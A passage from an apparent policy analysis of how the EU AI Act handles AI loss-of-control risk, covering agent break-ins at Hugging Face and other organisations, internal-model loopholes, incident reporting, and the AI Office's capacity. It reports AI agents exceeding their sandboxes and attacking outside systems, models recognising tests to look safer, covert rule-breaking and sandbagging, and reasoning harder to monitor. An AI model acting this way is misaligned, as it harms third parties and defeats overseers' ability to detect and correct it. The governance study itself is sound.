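The wiki fits even less well. Hennis finds that no part of the definition clearly applies to a dormant website full of messages between agents. He thinks OpenAI may not have been required to file the report, and he offers two possible reasons it did. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and OpenAI had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of its duties would have looked bad. If he is right, other companies can learn very little from the report about where the legal threshold lies.

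### Deadlines and near misses

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The Code sets deadlines for these reports, which start when a signatory learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
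| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A signatory that doesn't have all the facts by then must still report what it knows and record what is missing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

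The second row matters most here because it covers cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention. The Code evidently treats such a breach as one that could meet the definition. A company could reply that a voluntary code cannot widen a legal definition, and that the five-day deadline applies only if the breach also caused one of the harms on the Act's list.

The public dates suggest that OpenAI acted quickly in the Hugging Face case. It discovered its agents' role on 20 July and told the public on 21 July, and Commission officials say they heard before the public did. Under the five-day deadline, a proper report would have been due by 25 July. The wiki case looks worse, because if OpenAI's leadership knew about it for weeks, and if it was a serious incident at all, the company may have reported it after even the 15-day deadline.

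Both conditions matter because the system depends on harm having occurred. The Act does not mention near misses, such as an agent breaking out of its sandbox and being stopped by an engineer a minute before it reaches another company's network. For anyone worried about loss of control, such a case is nearly as informative as a successful attack.

The Code mentions near misses in three places, as Hennis points out. Signatories must consider them when identifying systemic risks, and a near miss can also require them to reassess their safety framework or update a model report. Hennis concludes that the Code uses near misses for tracking and not for reporting. That is slightly too strict, because according to act legal's summary, a report on a serious incident should include related patterns, such as data on near misses. Still, the AI Office receives this information only as part of a report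 on something else. A company whose agents have repeatedly almost escaped but never done any damage does not have to file an incident report.

One practical reason to leave out near misses is that agents often misbehave in tests. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and an office that received a report on each attempt would soon stop reading the reports. They suggest that reporting should depend on how much regulators would learn from an event, for instance because it was unexpected or showed that a company's security had failed. This seems a better test than whether the event caused harm, though companies would have to judge how surprising their own failures are. Companies could report many of these events periodically and in aggregate.

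The American states of California, New York and Illinois have tried something in between, with an identical definition that covers four kinds of reportable incident. Three of these kinds require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Because it does not require harm, the fourth kind in principle fits loss of control better than anything in Article 3(49). But the conditions are difficult to establish, and a regulator often needs a report to find out whether there was any deception. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face breach met all the conditions. According to GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Californian officials later said that the breach did not reach the state's threshold.

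The EU therefore officially learned of an incident that California's law did not require OpenAI to report. GovAI points out that the EU's rules also have a gap, because they do not require independent investigations of incidents. METR was able to investigate because OpenAI allowed it, and GovAI says the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions open.

### The released model and the unreleased one

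Two models took part in the Hugging Face breach, and the law treats them differently.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol (released) | The unreleased model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and testing exemption | Difficult to invoke, since the model was already on the market | Applies on its face |
| Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | Applied during the test | Applies only if the exemption fails |
| Duty to report | Applies if the harm was serious enough | Applies only if the exemption fails and the harm was serious enough |

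The Code plainly treats a model with and without its safeguards as the same model, since it requires signatories to let outside evaluators test the version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI could object that it never sold the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that it tested, which had the filters that protect customers switched off. This is not very convincing, because a provider that must include such a version in its risk assessment can hardly argue that the Act does not cover it when something goes wrong.

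For the unreleased model, the Commission would have to rely on one of the contested arguments about the exemption. It might find some support in the rule that providers must notify it as soon as they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Legislators evidently wanted supervision of these models to begin before release. But the rule does not imply that providers must also report what a model does in the laboratory.

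GPT-5.6 Sol happened to be involved because of how OpenAI set up its test. An honest report on that model's role would have to describe the whole attack, so the AI Office would learn about the unreleased model too. If OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model, the same agents might have done the same damage to the same company without any duty to report. This is how Bastians and Herbosch can hold both that the breach was reportable and that future ones may not be.

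Future cases may well be of the second kind. Arnold and Llerena expect companies' internal models to be more capable than the ones they sell, and to run with fewer safeguards when companies test the limits of what they can do. If the exemption is as broad as some lawyers say, the Act gives the least protection against the models that are most likely to escape and would do the most damage.

### What the Commission has yet to decide

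In early December Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. At that point the Commission had not found either company in breach of the Act, and no court had considered whether the exemption applies.

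Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, doubts that the Commission could do much even if it won. He told MLex that the AI Office can only impose fines and cannot restrict a model's presence on the European market. He overlooks Article 93, which gives the Commission the power to restrict it. His scepticism is more justified for the unreleased model, since a company loses nothing if the Commission withdraws a product it does not yet sell.

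The attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's break-ins and the start of the activity on the wiki all came before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The companies already had to comply with the Act, but they could also argue that the Commission may not fine them for what they did before that date. The Commission might avoid this argument by looking at the period since, because the duty to assess and reduce risks continues. The companies' answers to the question about how they have changed their practices would provide evidence for such a case.

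The Commission would probably also find it easier to build its case on GPT-5.6 Sol. It could argue that OpenAI failed to assess and contain a model it was already selling in Europe, without having to settle what Article 2 means. If it wins on that basis, developers will know that they must contain released models during tests, but not what obligations they have to the AI Office when only an unreleased model escapes.

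## A dangerous model that is never released

Suppose an American company trains a model called Osprey, using more than the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The company does not sell Osprey anywhere. About 500 engineers in California use it to write code, design experiments and train the company's next models.

EU law probably places no duty on the company as long as Osprey and all its users stay in California. The rest of the answer depends on passages of the Act that fit together poorly and that no court has yet interpreted.

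### What makes this case so important

Companies often place fewer restrictions on internal models than on those they sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read a company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. If a model with this access did not share its developers' goals, it would be well placed to weaken the software that monitors it or tamper with its successor's training, even before the company put it on sale.

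Another worry is that if AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems, progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

Companies' own figures suggest that such work is well under way. Kwon and Casper report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a lower figure for a later date, more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, so the two figures probably measure different things. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated more directly that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would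 take a skilled researcher a few days.

All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%, and Help Net Security reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Neither company claims to have automated its research, but a regulator can't sensibly treat the possibility as remote.

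### Training

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should, before starting the main training run, estimate how much computation a model will need. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission can fine it if it doesn't. The Commission considers a model's life to begin when this run starts, and expects the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks from then on. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

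So the rules can apply long before a release, but only to a "provider", which the Act defines as a company that develops a model *and* places it on the market. Osprey's maker has no plan to place Osprey on the market, so the company can probably start training without telling the EU.

This makes a company's intentions decisive, and they are difficult to check. If two companies carried out identical training runs but only one planned a European release, only that one would have to notify the Commission. Intentions can also change. Suppose the company meant to sell Osprey, notified the Commission, and then cancelled the release because the test results were alarming. Cancelling would be the responsible decision, but it would probably also end the company's duties to assess and reduce the model's risks, even if 500 engineers kept using it.

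### Internal testing

The testing exemption covers this stage. People disagree about whether it still applies when a test harms outsiders, as in the Hugging Face breach, but that question does not arise while Osprey stays in its test environment.

It is less clear when testing ends. Kwon and Casper point out that a model may pass gradually from experiments to everyday use. Ten researchers might try Osprey on old software bugs in March, and the whole research department might depend on it by June, without anyone having decided to launch it.

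### Internal deployment

The Act distinguishes between a general-purpose model, such as Osprey's trained network, and an AI system, which is a model together with the software and tools that let it do something. A company can bring a system under the Act by putting it into service "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market, so read alone it would not cover Osprey.

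Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, partly closes this gap by treating a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The engineers could do little with Osprey unless the company had connected it to code and computers, so it is already part of a system. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) considers this the more persuasive of two ways to bring internal models under the Act. He also suggests reading "placing on the market" to include use in the provider's own business, but concedes that this strains the phrase's ordinary meaning.

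The recital then exempts models that a company uses for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence seems to deny Osprey this exemption, because models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission read it this way in its 2024 questions and answers, limiting the exemption to models without systemic risk.

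The 2025 guidelines are less helpful. They list internal use as an example of placing a model on the market only if that use is essential for a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU, and the example does not mention systemic risk. Pistillo quotes only the words about internal processes, which makes the guidelines look more favourable to his argument than they are. Osprey's maker might be covered even under this narrower test. If AI writes most of the code behind a company's products, the company will have trouble arguing that its use of AI is not essential to them.

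The company could try two other exemptions. Article 3 excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The company uses Osprey for research and has not released it, and an article outranks a recital. But the exclusion is probably better read as covering work *on* a model before it is ready, much as a drug company may study a drug before selling it. Osprey is a finished tool for building other models. Pistillo makes the same distinction about the exemption for testing.

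Article 2 also exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25 contrasts this with "product-oriented" research. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo looks to EU chemicals law, under which scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while improving a production process counts as product-oriented. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception, but not one that helps to build a commercial chatbot. Kwon and Casper also think that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify.

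Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law counts privately funded and applied research as scientific. A laboratory with no products might therefore have a decent claim to the exemption, though Osprey's maker has a weak one.

### The location of the users

The company's best defence is that the Act covers systems put into service for use in the Union, and in the original case nobody there uses Osprey. This defence may fail if the company has European offices.

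| Who uses Osprey | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| Engineers in California, who keep the results there | The Act does not apply |
| Engineers in California, who send research results to colleagues in Paris | The Act may cover the *system*, because people in the EU use its output, but the duties on systemic risk concern *models* |
| Engineers in Dublin as well | The duties on systemic risk apply, if courts follow Recital 97 |

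The second row relies on Pistillo's argument about Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. Coverage alone would achieve little, because the Act places few or no duties on a system that only helps with software research.

A company can avoid the situation in the third row by denying its European staff access to Osprey. This would be much cheaper than leaving the EU market, since the company would keep all its European customers.

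If the duties did apply and the company had signed the Code of Practice, it could keep using Osprey only if it judged the risks acceptable. The Code (Samwald et al.) also requires signatories to run quick tests at points they define in advance, for example when more people get access to the model or when it gets new tools.

Kwon and Casper expect that the AI Office would still see little of an internal model, because the detailed model report is due only when a company places a model on the market. This seems to conflict with their own reading of Recital 97, because if internal deployment counts as placing on the market, it should also make the report due.

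Their stronger objection is that an internal model can change every day, since no customers need a stable version. The company might assess Osprey in January and then spend February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to other systems. Signatories must update their report after a material change, but the company judges what is material, and it could decide that each of these steps is too small to count.

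### The release of a successor

A year later the company sells Osprey 2 in Europe. It now has all the duties of a provider, at least for that model. Whether those duties also apply to the original Osprey depends on how the company made Osprey 2.

The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. If Osprey 2 is the first Osprey with some further training and filters for customers, its lifecycle began with the original run, so the company's duties cover the year of internal use. The Commission may still learn of that year only once it is over. If the company trained Osprey 2 from scratch and used the first Osprey only to write code and plan experiments, the two are separate models, and the first stays outside the Act.

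Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, is a borderline case. The Commission mentions it as one reason models are hard to tell apart, and favours a broad view of what counts as one model. It could therefore argue that a cheap model sold in Europe and the much larger internal model it was distilled from are the same model, which would let the AI Office supervise some of the most capable internal models. But if the smaller model had a large training run of its own, the company could make a good case that the two are separate.

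The Office would in any case learn something about Osprey. Under two requirements that Pistillo quotes from the Code, the report on Osprey 2 must describe any use of Osprey 2 to develop or oversee other models, and the company's plans to use other AI models to improve Osprey 2 over the next six months.

### How big is the gap?

Osprey may be an unusual case. Most leading developers sell models in the EU, so they have European revenue to lose and an AI Office to deal with. They also release most models eventually. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's finding from early 2026 that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. If a company plans to sell such a model in Europe, the company's duties begin with training and cover the months before release.

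This is a good reply for now, but it would become much weaker if companies started to keep their best models for themselves. Kwon and Casper think companies have strong reasons to do so, because a model that speeds up research may be worth more as a secret advantage than as a product. Unreleased models are also not a random sample, since companies may hold some back because they are too dangerous to sell.

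Another reply is that a company's paperwork on one model shows how it treats the others. In its safety framework, a signatory must take account of the models it is developing or using, as well as those it sells. The AI Office could compare the framework with what it hears from employees or the press. But a framework describes procedures only in general terms. The Office might learn what limit the company has set for a model that can copy itself, yet not know that Osprey is close to that limit. It can ask for more, but Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator has to know what to ask about, and that no user complaints or outside research will alert it to a problem with an internal model.

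California's law expressly covers internal use, whereas the EU's coverage depends on a recital and on where the engineers work. This is awkward for campaigners who turned to Brussels partly because the United States seemed unlikely to regulate. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and to send the state a confidential summary every quarter. New York's law is nearly identical, but it covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in that state, so it would probably not apply to Osprey. Both laws have weaknesses, since officials receive summaries without the test data behind them, and neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that requires a company to review its assessments.

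### Can a fine deter an irreversible harm?

People who fear extinction often object that a penalty after the event is useless, because a fine cannot undo the harm and there may be nobody left to collect it. Their objection also concerns incentives.

Suppose that using Osprey without safeguards carries a one in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing €10 trillion. The expected harm is €10 billion a year. If the company has a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act is €300 million. If the Commission could impose it only after a disaster, the expected fine would be €300,000 a year. Safeguards costing €150 million a year would prevent far more harm than they cost, but the threat of the fine would not persuade the company to pay for them.

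A higher maximum fine would help only a little, because a company cannot lose more than everything it owns, whether through fines or through liability for damage. A company that believes its model is safe will also ignore the fine, however large. A company's managers have some reason to be careful, since they would be among the victims of a global disaster, but they may underestimate the danger or fear that a less careful rival will overtake them.

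The objection does not apply to fines for missing precautions, which can help to prevent irreversible harm. Just as the police can fine a driver for speeding without waiting for a crash, the Commission can fine a provider before any harm occurs if it has failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. If the Commission had a 60% chance of catching the company in a given year and then imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be €180 million, and the safeguards would be worth buying.

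Osprey's maker also escapes this kind of fine, because EU law imposes no duty on it that it could breach beforehand. Other dangerous industries are supervised before a sale. Kwon and Casper mention that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit their plans for a trial before starting it.

### If the model belongs to a defence ministry

Suppose instead that a European defence ministry builds Osprey and uses it to develop military AI. Geography is no longer in question, but the AI Act still does not apply. Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* notes that the Act excludes AI systems for military, defence or national security purposes.

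This gap is deliberate. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and governments were unwilling to give the Commission power over it through a product safety law. The exclusion covers only systems used *exclusively* for these purposes. If the ministry let the police use Osprey for ordinary investigations, the Act could apply to that use. A company that sold the same model to the ministry and to private customers would still have duties under the Act for the commercial model.

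None of this makes a military Osprey less likely to escape control. It might be more dangerous than the company's version, because a ministry could connect it to weapons or military networks, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice a problem.

### If someone steals the weights

Suppose that Osprey belongs to the company again and a thief copies its weights. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code requires protection against theft throughout a model's life. A signatory that planned to sell Osprey in Europe would therefore have to guard the weights even before release. If the company never planned a European release, EU law probably does not require it to guard them. It would still want to protect the weights because they are valuable, but only as far as its own losses justify, and these could be much smaller than the public's.

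If the thief then posts the weights on a public website and Europeans download them, it is unclear whether the model has a provider, because the company developed Osprey but the thief released it. If a European firm builds a product on the stolen model, the Commission might treat that firm as the provider, as it does when the original developer has clearly ruled out use of a model in the EU. But the Commission wrote that rule for models that developers had supplied to others. A criminal group that runs Osprey in secret would not file a model report in any case.

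The theft would also remove the company's main safeguard, its ability to switch Osprey off. The same would happen if Osprey copied itself to outside servers.

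## Whether testing and the AI Office could detect a loss of control

A company can switch off a runaway model only if someone notices the problem in time. The AI Act leaves detection mainly to the company that built the model, and the AI Office gets most of its information from that same company. The Office probably could not detect a runaway model by itself. It might still help developers get better at detecting one, but it needs informative tests and enough skilled people to judge the results.

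### What the Office would need to know

The most direct evidence that a model is escaping control is a record of what its agents are doing. Developers keep these records on their own computers. The records did not help much in July 2026, because OpenAI did not recognise its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach until a week after the attack had ended.

Damage to an outsider is the next best evidence. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. After Hugging Face went public on 16 July, anyone in Brussels could have known that an AI agent had broken into a company, but not whose agent it was or, therefore, which company to question.

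Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The complaint is fair on behalf of MEPs but less fair to the Commission, whose officials say OpenAI told them before it told the public. Both MEPs and the Commission got the news from the company.

Because records and damage may reach the Office late or never, a lot depends on whether tests can reveal a dangerous model beforehand.

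### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which describes an attempt to train models not to misbehave covertly, for example by breaking a rule and hiding it or by deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers gave two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 different situations, o3 misbehaved covertly in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards. The rate for o4-mini fell from 8.7% to 0.3%.

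Some of the thirtyfold drop in covert actions may have come from models recognising the test. After training, the models remarked more often, in the reasoning they write out before answering, that somebody might be testing them. When the researchers manipulated this belief, covert actions became rarer in models that thought they were in a test and more common in models that did not. The researchers could not determine how much of the drop this explained.

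Test results can badly mislead a regulator if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.5%. If the next version still misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 99% of tests, they will measure 0.05%, and the developer can report a tenfold improvement even though the model is no safer.

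The problem has since affected outside testing. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Apollo had found no egregious misbehaviour in early tests of its model Claude Opus 4.6, but that the model talked so often about being tested that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. This is awkward for a law that relies on evaluation. Bengio and colleagues also conclude in their review that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

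Evaluators can look inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Outsiders rarely get the access this requires, but the Commission can demand it, which is one of the better arguments for giving these powers to a public authority.

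### What a clean result leaves open

A model that never recognises a test can still pass it by luck if the behaviour being tested for is rare. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and, as Hardwareluxx reports, found three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs. A tester who checked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had roughly a 2% chance of seeing at least one of the incidents. A 95% chance would have required checking about 88,000 runs.

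The incidents also required a misconfigured test environment, so these figures do not measure how inclined Claude is to break into things. But a real loss of control would probably also require a model with the wrong tendency and a human mistake, and standard tests seldom include the mistake. Rare failures also matter when a model has many users. A model that passes 1,000 runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would fail 3,000 times daily.

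Measuring ability has also become harder. METR's best-known measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026 METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached "at least 16 hours", and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to build, partly because skilled people have to do them first for comparison. A model above 16 hours may be slightly or vastly more capable than the last one measured, which makes it harder for a company to show which of the Code of Practice's capability tiers its model has reached.

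Researchers have mostly relied on reading a model's written reasoning, as Apollo and OpenAI did in 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI said its newest model's reasoning was harder to monitor, and the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about this. If models' reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor, regulators will lose a source of evidence that has been unusually easy to obtain and understand.

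Testing is still useful, because a developer learns something important if a model attacks a company's computers in a test, though rather little if it doesn't. Even an attack can be ambiguous, because a model that realises it is in a simulation may do things there that it would not do to a real target. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* lists loss-of-control risk assessment among its research priorities, so its contributors evidently consider the methods unfinished. The AI Office has to enforce a duty to use state-of-the-art evaluations, which cannot currently settle whether a model poses a loss-of-control risk.

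### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to The Next Web. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports a Commission official's figure of 38, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times estimate of about 40. These are presumably counts of the same unit at slightly different times. The whole AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 working on regulation and compliance.

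The drafters of the Code expected its safety chapter to apply to 5 to 15 providers. Thirty-eight people would then be two to eight per provider, and they have to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass manipulation as well as loss of control. A single evaluation of a model that detects when it is being tested could take several of them weeks.

In May five MEPs from several political groups, including Benifei, Sergey Lagodinsky and Axel Voss, wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources did not seem to match its tasks. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but Soares notes that these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 are approved, recruitment will take time, and people who can test frontier models can usually earn far more at the companies that build them.

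The Office also hires outside specialists. In 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for support with its work on AI safety, including loss of control. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and evaluation, as Mätzler reports. But testing requires access to the models, and The Next Web writes that the Office and its contractors struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before August 2026. The Commission had no power to demand access then. It can now do so if a company refuses, and it has promised a plan for more regular access.

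Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, concludes that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems right for loss of control, because the abilities that would make a model hard to stop should appear in those models first. But a less prominent developer with weaker security could then get little attention until something goes wrong.

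### Employees, customers and other informants

The AI Office is small, so it depends on other people to tell it where to look. Employees of AI companies are probably its most valuable sources, since they may know about a bad test result or a near miss that never reaches an official report. The Office's anonymous whistleblower tool accepts reports in any EU language and, according to Help Net Security, lets people track their reports through a secure inbox.

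Companies that build products on another company's model can use a separate channel to accuse the model's provider of breaching its duties. They must give their names and make a reasoned case. A company that depends on a model may not want to accuse its supplier, and it would also see only the released version.

The AI Office's general complaints tool for the public does not cover the duties of model providers, including the duty to reduce systemic risks. So if a user's agent ignores an instruction to stop and copies itself elsewhere, the tool is the wrong place to report it as a breach of those duties.

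All these channels work only if someone has recognised the problem. In the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI engineer could have reported the attack while it was happening only if they had noticed what the company as a whole had missed.

### The Scientific Panel

The Act also gives the Office a panel of up to 60 independent experts. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, almost nine months after applications closed. Their strongest power is to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs under the stricter rules for systemic risk. A simple majority must approve the alert, which must state the reasons and relevant facts. The Commission can then use its enforcement powers.

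Even without enough evidence for an alert, the Panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if at least a third of its members agree, though the Office may refuse. This power may prove more useful than alerts for loss of control, because outside experts will often have reason to question a provider long before they can justify an alert.

The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He was the founding executive director of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he has spent much of his career on the dangers that FLI's lobbyists hardly mentioned to legislators in 2022. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, which campaigned for strict rules on the most capable models.

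The European Commission also lists Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung as members, all of whom helped write the safety chapter of the Code. Charlotte Stix works at Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn co-founded. The Center for AI Safety announced that its researcher Mantas Mazeika had joined too (CAIS, 2026). A few years earlier, Thomas Metzinger was alone in raising uncontrollable AI in a Commission expert group.

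Sceptics of existential risk could object that people with known views on the risk are now advising on how seriously to take it. The independence rules forbid members to work for a provider or have a contract with one, as Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* explains, but they do not exclude people who campaigned for the law. The objection has some force, though less than it may seem. Most of the members work in academia, and 60 people chosen for subjects as different as cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power are unlikely to vote as a bloc. Testing for loss of control is also a small field, and most of its experts entered it because they were worried.

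Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, a commentary on the selection, focused more on members' industry ties and age. It argued that the best people often have some link to AI companies, such as a research grant or a contract to attack a model in tests, and that this was acceptable if enough members had none. It also called for members in their twenties and thirties who could do technical work themselves, and warned against "a panel of retirees".

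So far the Panel has mostly advised. On 9 October it held a special meeting on the summer's incidents, self-improving AI, and whether people can still monitor new models. It then suggested questions for the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. When the Panel met on 23 November, almost six months after its members were appointed, they were still discussing the scope of their first work on evaluations and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

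Whoever its members are, the Panel also has trouble getting the facts an alert must contain, because independent experts cannot automatically see what happens inside a company. They can notice a worrying trend across published results, but would struggle to notice that a particular model had recently started behaving strangely.

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 to test advanced models, has more staff than the AI Office but no power to force a company to do anything.

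| | AI Office's safety unit | UK AI Security Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 36 to 40 | More than 100 technical staff |
| Basis for access to models | The Commission can demand it, since August 2026 | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Experience with access in 2026 | Trouble getting access to Mythos, among others | Tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release |
| If a model seems dangerous | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it in the EU | The institute can advise and publish |

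The British tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, show why early access is useful. In September 2026 the institute reported that Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, had carried out attacks that nobody had asked for. It tampered with software to reach targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of the simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach. A regulator needs such figures to judge whether the next model is more likely to exceed its instructions.

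Companies may cooperate with the British institute partly because it cannot fine them, and because its skilled testers can find flaws before customers do. The AI Office has a harder time getting cooperation, since whatever it finds could become evidence against the company. But voluntary testing is least reliable when a company expects a damning report, because the company can delay or refuse access. The EU would be better protected if it had staff like the British institute's as well as its own powers, which would mostly require money and recruitment.

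### Three days and four months

By OpenAI's account, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. The official response took much longer.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the attack ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face announces the breach | 16 July | 3 |
| OpenAI discovers its agents' likely role | 20 July | 7 |
| The Commission's enforcement powers begin | 2 August | 20 |
| First formal requests for information | 24 August | 42 |
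| Specific questions about the incidents | 6 November, or October according to Bloomberg | 116 at most |
| The Commission is still assessing the replies | Early December | More than 140 |

The first three weeks were bad luck, because the Commission could not yet use its powers. The rest was typical of such procedures. For example, the Office must consult the AI Board of national representatives before it tests a model itself. The Board met on 18 November and did not expect to meet again until early March, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*. The Office could presumably consult it in writing, however.

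Under the Code, four weeks is enough for most outside evaluations. Even if the Office worked quickly, giving a company one week to answer and finishing a test in four, the process would take more than ten times as long as the attack. No plausible increase in staff would close this gap, since most of the time is taken up by deadlines, consultation and careful testing.

### Is speed the right standard?

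Defenders of the Act can answer that the Office was designed to make sure developers prepare beforehand, not to intervene within hours. An aviation authority similarly makes sure pilots have trained for an engine failure, rather than taking over the controls when one happens. Risto Uuk of FLI told The Next Web that companies should take "preventive action, not merely corrective action after harm has occurred". After the break-ins, Commission officials also called on developers to have tools for monitoring their own systems, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

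The events of July support this answer. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated but were exchanging messages, and for more than a week nobody at the company understood what they had done. An alarm on unexpected traffic between agents might have revealed the problem within hours. The Office can ask for such measures in advance. It could also ask each provider to release a harmless test agent from its sandbox and report how long the staff took to notice. The Office would learn more from this test than from a longer safety framework.

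Prevention does require the Office to tell whether providers follow good practice or only document it well. In November several organisations and two MEPs wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to check such claims, for example about test results. Henna Virkkunen told dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that competition was fierce and that there was clearly a danger of companies selling products they had not tested enough.

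The aviation comparison also has a limit. Authorities learned to prevent crashes largely by investigating earlier ones, and each crash was over when the investigation began. A permanent loss of control would have to be prevented without that kind of practice, and the Office would be judging developers' precautions with tests that the models may recognise. The Office can learn most from incidents that end well, so the Commission's questions about what OpenAI and Anthropic have changed since the summer are worth asking even months late, provided that one of those 36 to 40 people has time to check the answers.

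## Experiments on how risk framing affects the public and legislators

Critics of existential-risk campaigning say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already does, and that this suits large AI companies. If they are right, people who went to Brussels because they feared extinction may have made good rules harder to pass. Researchers have tested part of the first claim on members of the public. They have also tested how legislators respond to different messages about AI, though none of those messages were about extinction.

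### The distraction claim

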